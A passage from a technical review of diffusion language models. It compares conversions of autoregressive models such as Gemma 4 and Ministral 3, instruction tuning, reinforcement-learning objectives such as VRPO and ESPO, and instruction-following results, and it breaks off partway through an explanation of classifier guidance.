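The DiffusionGemma Team give four reasons for the lower scores: they skipped diffusion pretraining, they kept the supervised stage short to save compute, they used SD-RL to target very low latency rather than the best possible quality, and they inherited a network design, training settings and data mixture that suit AR models.

Their experiments support the second reason best. Scores rose steadily throughout the supervised stage, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and the thinking mode improved faster than the short-answer mode. Longer supervised training would probably have helped, though nobody has shown that the gain would remain after SD-RL.

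The evidence on whether lower latency reduces quality is mixed. SD-RL improved quality over the first-stage model, but the team did not report a run with the reward alone and no pressure toward fewer steps, which would show how much quality was lost to speed. They found that the final model gains little from more than 48 steps, whereas the first-stage model kept improving up to 192. A user therefore can't recover much of any lost quality by running the final model for more steps.

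The team did not test the other two reasons experimentally. Doing so would mean pretraining a diffusion model of Gemma 4's size, and perhaps redesigning it, which would take roughly as much compute as conversion is meant to save.

Block length is another possible cause, though the team does not list it. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on NVIDIA's converted 8-billion-parameter model. The average score over ten tests was 64.0% with blocks of 4 tokens, 65.4% with 8, 63.2% with 16 and 61.8% with 32. They used an idealized sampler that reproduces what the model would write if it filled one token at a time, so errors from parallel filling can't explain the decline. DiffusionGemma's blocks are eight times longer than the longest they tried.

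### Results of other conversions

Other groups have converted AR models with different recipes, and most of their models lost less performance. The table compares each converted model's average score under diffusion decoding with that of its AR parent. Each row uses its own set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. Ling is a family of AR models from Ant Group, where most of Bie's co-developers work.

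| Converted model | AR parent | Noise and block length | Tests | Parent | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma 26B | Gemma 4 26B | random tokens, 256 | 14 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | masks, whole passage | 8 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini 16B | Ling-mini-2.0 | masks, 32 | 47 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash 100B | Ling-flash-2.0 | masks, 32 | 47 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B | Ministral 3 8B with further AR training | masks, up to 32 | 6 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
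| Sigma 8B | Ministral 3 8B with further AR training | Gaussian noise, 32 | 6 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| BYOD-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | masks, whole answer | 9 | 58.8 | 48.7 |

Taken at face value, three conversions improved on their parents. In each case, something other than diffusion may explain the gain.

### Changing the model gradually

An AR network is trained to attend only to earlier tokens, and suddenly switching it to attend in both directions can destroy much of what it has learned. According to Bie and colleagues, Dream's developers made this switch gradually. They also kept the AR convention that each position predicts the next token, and they weighted the loss differently for different tokens. Dream's average score across eight tests is 2 points below Qwen2.5's, but ARC-Challenge is an outlier. Dream leads by 8 points on that test and trails by an average of 3.4 points on the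 other seven.

Bie and colleagues treat an AR model as block diffusion with one-token blocks, so they converted it by raising the block length from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, training on a moderate amount of text at each length. At 4,096 tokens, a block covers the whole training passage and the network no longer needs a second, clean copy of the text, so each training step takes much less compute. They did most of the training at this length, then shortened the blocks in stages back to 32 so that the finished model could cache earlier blocks.

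Bie and colleagues also blocked attention between unrelated documents packed into the same training passage. An AR model can tolerate some contamination from an earlier document, but a model that attends in both directions may use words from the next document to fill its blanks. They found this change more important than Dream's loss weighting or training on passages of random length.

LLaDA2.0-flash scored a point higher than Ling-flash, but Bie and colleagues also ran their own instruction tuning after the conversion, and its effects are hard to separate from those of diffusion. The results for the smaller model suggest that both matter. LLaDA2.0-mini beat Ling-mini by about 10 points on HellaSwag and 11 on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a given passage, and better tuning could easily produce these gains. LLaDA2.0-mini trailed by 9 points on GPQA, 16 on a set of logic puzzles and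 4.5 on average over eight mathematics tests. These losses, like DiffusionGemma's, are on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

The same pattern appears in SDAR, a family of block diffusion models built from Alibaba's Qwen3. Bie and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of its AR parent. In the tests that Fu and colleagues compiled, the 8-billion-parameter chat version nearly matched Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with 91.3% against 92.4%, but solved only 10.0% of the AIME 2025 problems against 22.1%. LLaDA2.0-mini scored within half a point of Ling-mini on GSM8K, but 36.7% against 47.7% on the same AIME problems. The pattern might arise because a small error rate per token does more harm over thousands of tokens of reasoning than over a short answer, but none of these groups tested that. The SDAR comparison also used different test software for the two kinds of model. Fu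 and colleagues ran the AR models in their own system and the diffusion models in their developers' software.

### Keeping the autoregressive loss

Fu and colleagues never ask their model to give up left-to-right prediction. Their loss has two parts:

L = L_AR + α · L_diff

L_AR is the ordinary next-token loss and L_diff is the block diffusion loss. As in other block diffusion training, the network processes an intact and a masked copy of each passage. Here each token in the intact copy attends only to earlier tokens, so the intact copy can supply both the AR loss and the context for the masked blocks. Both the AR mode and the diffusion mode scored highest with a weight of α = 0.3.

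Fu and colleagues converted Ministral 3, an AR model from Mistral, in two stages. They first trained it for another trillion tokens with the AR loss alone, then for 300 billion tokens with the joint loss. To see which parts of the recipe mattered, they added them one at a time in runs of 25 billion tokens and averaged the model's scores on six mathematics and coding tests under diffusion decoding. The average was 54.2% with the plain block diffusion recipe. It rose to 57.1% after changes to how the loss was averaged and how masking rates were chosen, to 62.8% when the runs started from the model with the extra AR training, and to 70.3% when the AR loss was added.

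Fu and colleagues interpret the gain from the extra AR training as a sign that a stronger AR model plans further ahead and so converts more easily. The gain may simply reflect a better starting model. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for an AR checkpoint with the same network and a trillion tokens of AR pretraining, apparently the one that Fu and colleagues converted. It averages 69.8% on the six tests, against 57.4% for the original Ministral 3, so the extra training made the AR model itself much better at mathematics and code. Comparing the finished diffusion model with the original Ministral 3 would credit diffusion with a 13-point gain that came almost entirely from the extra AR training.

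Training with the diffusion loss alone left the model at 62.8%, 7 points below the AR checkpoint, and adding the AR loss restored those points. The AR loss apparently helped mainly by preventing the model from losing what it had already learned.

Fu and colleagues also ran a control that the other conversions lack, training the AR checkpoint on the same 25 billion tokens with only the AR loss. This control averaged 70.1% on the six tests, while the jointly trained model averaged 70.6% with AR decoding and 69.8% with diffusion decoding. These differences are well within the noise, since HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems. With short blocks and few tokens filled per step, conversion barely changed accuracy on these tests.

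Results for the instruction-tuned model depend on who ran the tests. Fu and colleagues report an average of 63.6% over ten tests under AR decoding and 63.2% under diffusion decoding. When Yang and colleagues reran the diffusion mode, they got 59.9%. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where the score fell from 46.7% to 30.0%. That test has 30 problems, so the model solved 14 in one run and 9 in the other, and such a small test is weak evidence about any single model.

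Another NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026), avoids forgetting by leaving the AR model's weights unchanged. The AR model reads the prompt and the finished text, and a separate diffusion network fills each new block of masks. Each layer of the diffusion network uses information stored by the corresponding layer of the AR model. This design needs more memory because the computer has to hold both networks. In the DiffusionGemma table, it would by construction remove the loss between the first two columns, so any loss would appear in the third.

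### Sigma and continuous diffusion

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released Sigma, the first continuous diffusion models for text at 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma represents each token as a vector of 16 numbers and generates text in blocks of 32 tokens.

Yang and colleagues used the same text, the same joint loss and the same kind of AR starting point as Nemotron, so the two projects differ mainly in the kind of noise. They trained for over 300 billion tokens, which took about 19,200 hours on GB200 chips for the larger model. A 3-billion-parameter version trained from scratch learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than the version that started from AR weights. Leaving out the AR loss made a 3-billion-parameter model worse on every test.

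At first, the token vectors drifted together during training until five directions accounted for over 90% of their variation. Tokens that lie close together are easy to confuse when the network's estimate is slightly off, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty that spreads the vectors evenly over a sphere. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 69.7% to 71.2%. The table lists its scores in percent beside those of the autoregressive model it was converted from and the Nemotron diffusion model.

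| Test | AR starting point | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B | Sigma 8B, diffusion | Sigma 8B, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.9 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 84.8 |
| Minerva Math (competition problems) | 69.2 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| HumanEval | 59.2 | 62.8 | 65.1 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 53.1 | 57.3 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| MBPP+ | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 67.5 |

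Sigma gained on three tests and lost on three. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, so a lead on those problems counts twice in the average.

The sampler also gave Sigma help that its parent did not have. It used 256 denoising steps for each block of 32 tokens, eight times as many passes through the network as AR decoding needs. At each step it also applied guidance, which here exaggerates the influence of the preceding text. The network predicts the clean vectors once with that text, e(c), and once without it, e(∅), and the sampler uses

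e(∅) + w · [e(c) − e(∅)]

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and Sigma used w = 3. A second setting sharpened the predictions further. Yang and colleagues chose these values by trying many combinations on benchmarks included in the six tests, which slightly favours Sigma. With 32 steps per block, Sigma's average fell to 70.2%, the same as the Nemotron model's.

The abstract also states that Sigma outperforms masked diffusion models and AR baselines on hard reasoning tests such as MATH-500 and AIME after supervised fine-tuning. The detailed results support this only against some rivals. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Sigma beat LLaDA and Dream by a wide margin, but it scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on AIME 2024, against 84.6% and 30.0% for the Nemotron diffusion model and 84.8% and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. The evidence is stronger that continuous diffusion can now match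 masked diffusion at this scale when both start from the same AR model, which nobody had shown before.

### Conversion in a few hours

Most of the conversions above used hundreds of billions of tokens. Kuiper and Bagheri used about a thousandth of that, converting four instruction-tuned AR models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B) with at most 102 million tokens each, in three to four hours on one GPU. They froze all the original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to existing layers and made up 4% to 6% of each model. They also let every position attend to every other and trained the models to fill in masked tokens in answers.

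Each converted model took the same tests as its parent, and all four lost most in mathematics and code. The converted Llama model averaged 41.4% on two mathematics tests and two coding tests, against 65.4% for its parent, but its 54.6% average on five multiple-choice tests was slightly above its parent's 53.4%. On HumanEval, 28% of the programs from a longer-trained Llama version were not valid code, while all of the parent's were valid.

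The multiple-choice result shows how much the text used for conversion can matter. Almost a fifth of the training examples were multiple-choice questions, many from the training portions of the same benchmarks. Training on this format may have raised the scores and hidden some of the damage from conversion. Mathematics and code require long answers whose parts must fit together, so they measure text generation more directly.

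Doubling the Llama model's training raised its average by only half a point, with gains on five tests and losses on four. Kuiper and Bagheri suggest that longer training alone may not be enough and the adapters may need to cover more of the network. Even so, their best model, converted from Gemma 2, averaged 50.6%, close to the 51.9% that LLaDA 8B Instruct scored on the same tests after 130,000 GPU-hours of pretraining.

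### Mercury 2

Mercury 2, a closed model from Inception, has the highest scores of any diffusion model in several of these tests. Its size is not public, and it is not known whether Inception trained it from scratch or converted an AR model. The DiffusionGemma Team tested it through its public interface and compared it with their own model. The table gives scores in percent, with Mercury 2 at its high reasoning setting.

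| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 69.1 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| HumanEval | 98.8 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| HiddenMath (private) | 87.2 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Natural2Code (private) | 96.3 | 94.0 | 79.1 |

Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so a diffusion model can match a good AR model on hard mathematics and programming. Without a parent or matched AR model for comparison, we can't tell from these scores how much diffusion helped or hurt. Mercury 2 did much worse on Natural2Code, one of two tests that Google keeps private. Google's own models may suit that test unusually well, or Mercury 2 may have been trained on some of the public tests.

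Scores that developers measure for a rival's model can also be wrong. The same comparison lists LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a later 100-billion-parameter model in the LLaDA2.0 line, at 80.0% on AIME but only 45.0% on GSM8K and 6.8% on MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems in other languages. A model that solves most competition problems is unlikely to fail half of a set of school problems, and LLaDA2.0-mini, a sixth the size of Flash, scored 94.2% on GSM8K in its developers' own tests. The low scores probably come from a fault in the testing, such as software that failed to find the final answer in the model's output.

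## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5 Instruct and Gemma 4 get much of their skill from training after pretraining. Supervised tuning on example answers needs few changes for diffusion models, and researchers at ByteDance were scaling it up in 2023. Reinforcement learning has been much harder to adapt to diffusion models.

### Instruction tuning in 2023

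Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Language Models Can Perform Many Tasks with Scaling and Instruction-Finetuning*, turned XLM-RoBERTa, a family of text-understanding models, into text generators. The four models, which range from 86 million to 9.7 billion parameters, had been pretrained to fill in a small, fixed share of missing words in 167 billion tokens of text in 100 languages. Ye and colleagues trained them further with the full range of masking rates on Flan, a public collection of more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. A separate predictor estimated the length of each answer, and the model then filled in that many blanks.

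For their strictest test, Ye and colleagues removed all German from the tuning data and then asked the models, which had seen German only in pretraining, to translate it into English. Their scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose with model size from 7.2 to 22.5, 27.3 and 28.7. An autoregressive transformer trained directly on 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences scored 33.3. The diffusion models were given the correct length of each translation, which was some help to them.

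The same approach failed at reasoning. On GSM8K and a German version of it, even the largest model rarely got an answer right. Ye and colleagues point out that in translation the input determines most of the output, whereas each step of a word problem depends on numbers the model has already written, so it must fill the blanks in a workable order. In the example they traced, the model did this, writing the ideas first, then the formulas, then the results, but the results were wrong. They suspected that the model was too small or that its pretraining text contained too little code and scientific writing. When they tuned LLaMA 13B, an AR model from Meta, with the same diffusion loss, its arithmetic improved, but it wrote some results before the formulas that should have produced them.

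LLaDA's later results suggest that model size was not the main obstacle. LLaDA has fewer parameters than the largest XLM-RoBERTa, yet it solved 77.5% of GSM8K problems after supervised tuning. Its pretraining used about 14 times as much text, including code and mathematics, and covered every masking rate from the start.

### Prompts, answers and their length

Nie and colleagues tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers for three epochs. They left the prompt intact, masked the answer as they had masked pretraining passages, and applied the pretraining loss to the masked tokens.

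An AR model writes until it produces an end marker, but a masked diffusion model starts from a fixed number of blanks and must fill any that the answer doesn't need. LLaDA learns to fill these with end markers. During tuning, the software pads every answer with end markers to the length of the longest answer in its mini-batch, so a 20-token answer gets 480 of them if the longest has 500 tokens. The model treats the markers as ordinary tokens, and the software deletes them after generation. Nie and colleagues found that the number of blanks hardly affects the results. More blanks do require more computation, because every denoising step processes all of them, including those that end up empty.

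Nie and colleagues replaced this format in iLLaDA. They put a single end marker after each answer, joined all the examples into one long text, and cut training passages of 8,192 tokens from it. Masks can fall anywhere in a passage, including on the prompts, so tuning works like pretraining on a different text. To answer a question, iLLaDA adds a block of masks after the prompt and fills it, repeating this until an end marker appears. A short answer therefore takes less computation than a long one, as it does for an AR model.

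Nie and colleagues also tuned for much longer than they had with LLaDA, making 12 passes over a 25-billion-token dataset. Scores on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro generally kept rising with more epochs, and they stopped only because of the cost. They connect this with the benefit diffusion models get from repeated pretraining data. They did not compare the two formats with everything else held equal, so the effect of the new format is unknown.

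### iLLaDA after tuning

The table gives the instruction-tuned models' scores in percent.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B (AR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.5 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.0 | 43.3 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (MMLU with errors corrected) | 68.9 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.5 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
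| MBPP | 41.0 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 54.5 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

iLLaDA beats LLaDA on every test but trails Qwen2.5 by 10 points on average and by about 20 on MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. Before tuning, the two models had been level. Nie and colleagues believe that the gap is largely due to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had after its supervised tuning and iLLaDA did not.

On the five tests that the base and tuned comparisons share, tuning raised iLLaDA's average from 60.6% to 68.2% and Qwen2.5's from 62.4% to 81.5%. iLLaDA's MMLU score fell by 3 points, and its MBPP score barely moved. These results fit Nie and colleagues' explanation, but the fit depends on the lower base scores that Dream's developers measured for Qwen2.5. With Alibaba's figures, the base Qwen2.5 averages 68.4%, 8 points ahead of the base iLLaDA. Alibaba's figures are also the better match, because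 most of the tuned Qwen2.5 scores in the table are identical to Alibaba's published scores. On that basis, more than half of the final 13-point gap existed before tuning.

Tuning the Qwen2.5 base model on iLLaDA's 25 billion tokens, without reinforcement learning, could separate the remaining causes. If the tuned model ended up close to iLLaDA, the rest of the gap would come from Alibaba's tuning data and reinforcement learning. If it stayed far ahead, the lack of reinforcement learning could not be the main reason for the gap. Giving both models reinforcement learning with the same prompts and rewards could then show whether the diffusion model gains as much. Nie and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for iLLaDA to future work, but others have tried it on LLaDA and Dream.

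### The probability of an answer

Most reinforcement learning for language models relies on the policy gradient. For a prompt and an answer y with reward R(y), the weights should move in the direction

average over sampled answers y of [ R(y) · ∇ log p(y | prompt) ]

The symbol ∇ denotes the change to the weights that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. Each answer contributes a change that makes that answer more likely, and a higher reward makes the change larger.

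Most work on diffusion models adapts GRPO, a widely used version of this rule. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get the advantage A, which is positive only for answers that beat the average. Because the weights change while the model is still training on a group, GRPO also multiplies A by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how much any one group can change the model.

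An autoregressive model computes the probability of an answer directly. For a diffusion model, that probability is a sum over every order in which the blanks can be filled, and even a ten-token answer has 3,628,800 orders. The methods differ mainly in what they use instead of this sum.

Diffu-GRPO, introduced in *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), is the earliest substitute for the exact probability of an answer and takes the least compute. It masks the whole answer and a random part of the prompt, runs the network, and reads off the probability of each answer token as if the tokens were independent. Different prompt masks give slightly different estimates, which makes the training data more varied.

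In the city example, suppose a model produces New York, Los Angeles, New Angeles and Los York equally often, and the reward is 1 for a real city and 0 otherwise. The advantages are +½ for the two real cities and −½ for the two mismatches. Each word appears in one real city and one mismatch, so under this estimate the updates to its probability cancel, and the model learns nothing about which words belong together. If the software also showed the network "New" followed by one blank, the reward would raise the probability of "York" and lower that of "Angeles". *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* calls the diffu-GRPO estimate "severely biased".

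### Using the bound

The ELBO is a natural replacement, because its random maskings include exactly such half-filled answers. Its weakness is noise, since the software can afford only a few maskings per answer and each gives a different estimate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, worked on this problem for preference optimization, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning. The model does not write answers during this training. It learns from fixed pairs, each with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. With B for the ELBO of an answer under the model and B_ref for its ELBO under a frozen copy of the original model, the loss for a pair is −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and

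s = β · [ (B(w) − B_ref(w)) − (B(l) − B_ref(l)) ]

The loss falls when the model raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Noise in the estimate of s makes the loss vary and also biases it, because the loss is a curved function of s. For example, if the true s is 0, the loss is 0.69. An estimate that is +2 half the time and −2 the other half is right on average, but it gives an average loss of 1.13. Zhu and colleagues prove that this bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimate, and that the extra variance in the loss is at most four times the estimate's variance.

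Their method, VRPO, reduces the noise in three ways. It uses eight masked copies of each answer and gives each its own masking rate, which they prove is the best use of a fixed number of copies. It also shows the same masked copies to the model and its frozen copy, so their errors are similar and largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the two estimates each had a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.95, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 14 for uncorrelated estimates.

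Zhu and colleagues applied VRPO to LLaDA with 350,000 preference pairs. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, gained 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP. It also gained 4.0 points on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

ESPO brings the bound into full reinforcement learning. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, object to earlier methods that split the bound into one term per token and treated each term as that token's probability. Only the whole sum bounds the probability of an answer, and the separate terms have no such meaning. ESPO therefore treats the whole answer as one action:

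1. The current model writes a group of answers to a prompt with its usual sampler.
2. A reward function scores each answer, and the software subtracts the group's average to get the advantage A.
3. For an answer of n tokens, the software picks a number m between 1 and n at random, masks m of the tokens, and runs the network. It adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens and multiplies the sum by n/m. The average over several maskings estimates the bound B.
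4. It makes this estimate with the weights that wrote the answer, giving B_old, and with the weights in training, giving B_new.
5. It computes the ratio ρ = exp[ (B_new − B_old) / n ].
6. It takes the smaller of ρ · A and the same product with ρ clipped to lie near 1. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to ½ (B_new − B_ref)², which keeps the model close to a reference copy.
7. It adjusts the weights to raise the average of this quantity over the group, and the cycle repeats.

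Dividing by n in step 5 is essential. If training raises the log-probability of a 256-token answer by 0.05 per token, the ratio is e^12.8, or about 360,000, without the division and 1.05 with it. The result is no longer the ratio of the two probabilities, but at the start of an update it still pushes the weights in the same direction for each answer. Ou and colleagues chose the squared penalty for a similar reason. The usual estimator contains an exponential, and the model failed to learn Sudoku with it.

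A second Sudoku experiment combined two ways of estimating likelihood (one fully masked pass or the bound) with two definitions of the action (each token or the whole answer). Both versions with the fully masked pass learned little. With the bound, the version that treated each token as an action learned at first and then collapsed, and only the version that treated the whole answer as the action learned steadily.

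The next table shows Ou and colleagues' comparison, with accuracy in percent averaged over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The wd1 method avoids the probability ratio. According to *DACA-GRPO (2026)*, wd1 gives each answer in a group two weights, one to reinforce it and one to suppress it, both computed from the advantages.

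| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, supervised tuning only | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| with wd1 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| with ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Dream, supervised tuning only | 79.3 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 80.2 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 61.7 |
| with wd1 | 80.5 | 45.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
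| with ESPO | 81.3 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 71.8 |

ESPO has the highest average in every column, but its lead varies. On the two puzzles, where every number in the answer constrains the others, it gains 56 to 70 points over supervised tuning. On the mathematics tests it gains 2 to 6 points, and the three methods are within about a point of each other on Dream there. Diffu-GRPO, whose estimate ignores how the tokens depend on each other, still raised Dream from 8.5% to 61.7% on Sudoku but did little for LLaDA, so the bias does not always prevent learning, and the starting model also matters.

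Ou and colleagues trained a separate model for each test, on problems of the same kind. The puzzle scores are evidence that the method can teach a diffusion model a narrow skill, but they are little evidence about general instruction-following. No AR model went through the same training, so we cannot tell from the table whether diffusion models benefit less from reinforcement learning. ESPO added 2.5 points to LLaDA's MATH score and VRPO added 3.0 on HumanEval, whereas iLLaDA trails Qwen2.5 by 19 points on both tests. Unless reinforcement learning on a larger scale does far more for diffusion models than these experiments suggest, iLLaDA's lack of it explains only part of the gap.

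### Errors in the bound, and the path as an alternative

Even without noise, the bound differs from the true log-probability. *GDSD (2026)* notes that reinforcement learning works with as few as four masked copies per answer, but that the bias of the bound can make training collapse. One possible cause is that training lowers the bound for answers it tries to suppress, which doesn't guarantee that they become less likely. Raising the bound does guarantee that an answer is at least as likely as the bound.

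A model might be able to write an answer in two orders, each with probability 0.4. The answer's true probability is the average of the two, 0.4, and the bound also gives 0.4. If training lowers the probability of one order to 0.0004, the bound implies a probability of 0.013, about a thirtieth of the old value, but the true probability only halves, to 0.2. A sampler that always uses the other order still writes the answer as often as before.

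A different family of methods avoids the bound by scoring the path that the sampler actually took. A path z is the sequence of partly filled texts from the first blanks to the finished answer. Its probability is a product with one factor per denoising step, because each step depends only on the text before it. The reward depends only on where the path ends, so the policy gradient can use paths in place of answers:

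average over sampled paths z of [ R(y) · ∇ log p(z | prompt) ]

This is exact and does not require summing over the paths that the sampler did not take. MDPO, which Nie and colleagues list among the methods suitable for iLLaDA, takes this approach and treats the denoising steps as a series of decisions. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models (2026)* adds that each step involves two choices, which positions to fill and which tokens to put there. Including the probability of the positions greatly improved its results. However, Ou and colleagues call such methods computationally heavy. A path with 256 steps has 256 factors, and each generally needs its own pass through the network, whereas the bound needs only a handful of masked copies.

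Later work has mostly kept the bound and tried to estimate it better or faster. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models (2026)* lists BGPO, which uses more random samples, and GDPO, which replaces part of the random sampling with a fixed scheme. It also covers AGRPO, which derives the gradient directly and needs no probability ratio. *LLaDA2.1 (2026)* describes earlier reinforcement learning for diffusion models as limited to small-scale experiments. Its own method computes the bound for all blocks of an answer in parallel. Its developers say this is orders of magnitude faster and makes training on long answers practical.

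### IFEval and Tau2

The tests on which iLLaDA trails Qwen2.5 measure knowledge, mathematics and programming in models trained to answer requests, not instruction-following itself. The evidence for LLaDA was even weaker. In the first version of the LLaDA paper, Nie and colleagues supported their claim of strong instruction-following with sample conversations. In one, LLaDA quotes two lines of a Robert Frost poem, translates them into Chinese and German, and writes a five-sentence poem with every sentence starting with C, as the user asked. These samples show that the model can follow such instructions, but not how often it does.

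IFEval measures instruction-following directly, using prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Tau2 is a harder test of the same ability. In its Retail, Airline and Telecom versions, the model acts as a customer service agent and has to complete a task for the customer over many turns. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives results on both tests for the converted model and its AR parent. The table shows scores in percent with thinking on.

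| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, AR decoding | DiffusionGemma, diffusion decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Tau2 Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 76.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 |

DiffusionGemma scores 1.3 points below Gemma 4 on IFEval and 14 points below it on Tau2 Retail. Much of the difference between these gaps comes from Gemma 4's lower failure rate on IFEval. The conversion to diffusion roughly doubled the failure rate on both tests, from 1.3% to 2.6% on IFEval and from 14.5% to 28.5% on Retail.

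The length of the Tau2 tasks may explain why failures are so much more common there than on IFEval. If a task required ten correct turns in a row, Gemma 4's Retail score would correspond to a failure rate of 1.6% per turn and DiffusionGemma's to 3.3%, close to their rates on IFEval. The team did not measure failures per turn, and ten is only an example, but the calculation shows how a small weakness at following single instructions could cause many more failures in long tasks. This explanation fits the other two versions of Tau2 less well, because DiffusionGemma's failure rate was only about 30% higher than Gemma 4's on those.

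For models this strong, IFEval is close to its ceiling. Mercury 2, the closed diffusion model from Inception, scores 97.0 at its high reasoning setting, too close to DiffusionGemma's 97.4 to rank the two. IFEval remains useful for weaker models. Nemotron's 14-billion-parameter diffusion model scores only 72.1, and VRPO's 4-point gain on LLaDA was large enough to detect. With thinking off, Gemma 4 still scores 97.8 on IFEval, although its score on Retail drops from 85.5 to 79.0. DiffusionGemma falls to 94.5 on IFEval and 57.5 on Retail, which suggests that it depends more on reasoning before it answers than its parent, Gemma 4, does.

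Most of the loss on Retail comes from the change in Gemma 4's weights, which accounts for ten of the 14 points even when the new weights generate one token at a time. Diffusion decoding accounts for the other four, and it causes no loss on IFEval. On the 14 reasoning and coding tests, by contrast, decoding accounts for more of the loss than the weights do. The team's reinforcement learning may have contributed, because it rewarded instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, and the team does not name agent tasks among its targets. The reinforcement learning also made the model's answers shorter, which could hurt in a long exchange that requires careful checking. The report lists no Tau2 scores for Mercury 2 or any other diffusion model, so the estimate of the loss on agent tasks is based on this one conversion.

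## The theoretical case for finer control

IFEval and Tau2 test how well a model follows instructions in its prompt. A developer can also control a model by changing its predictions while it generates, so that the text is polite, leads up to a fixed ending or follows a given sentence structure. Retraining the model for each requirement is expensive and, according to Li and colleagues, makes requirements hard to combine. Most work on controllable generation therefore keeps the weights fixed and steers the model from outside.

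Researchers give four reasons why diffusion should make steering easier:

- A diffusion model can take account of fixed text to the right of the gap it is filling, as well as to the left.
- At every step it has a draft of the whole output, or of a whole block, that a classifier can judge.
- Some kinds of diffusion can change tokens that they chose earlier.
- Continuous diffusion represents text as vectors, so software can move the draft toward a wanted attribute in small steps.

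How much each reason is worth depends on the kind of diffusion and on what AR models can already do.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Diffusion and AR methods start from the same equation. Let x be a text and y an attribute, such as positive sentiment. The language model supplies p(x), and a classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability that the text has the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts that have it:

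p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result. Guidance drops it and adds an exponent γ, the guidance strength:

p_γ(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^γ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The software computes the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0 the classifier has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Values above 1 exaggerate the attribute and reduce variety.

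Suppose a model is completing "The food was" and gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4. A classifier for positive sentiment scores the two completions 0.9 and 0.2.

- With γ = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. They add up to 0.62, so "good" gets 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87.
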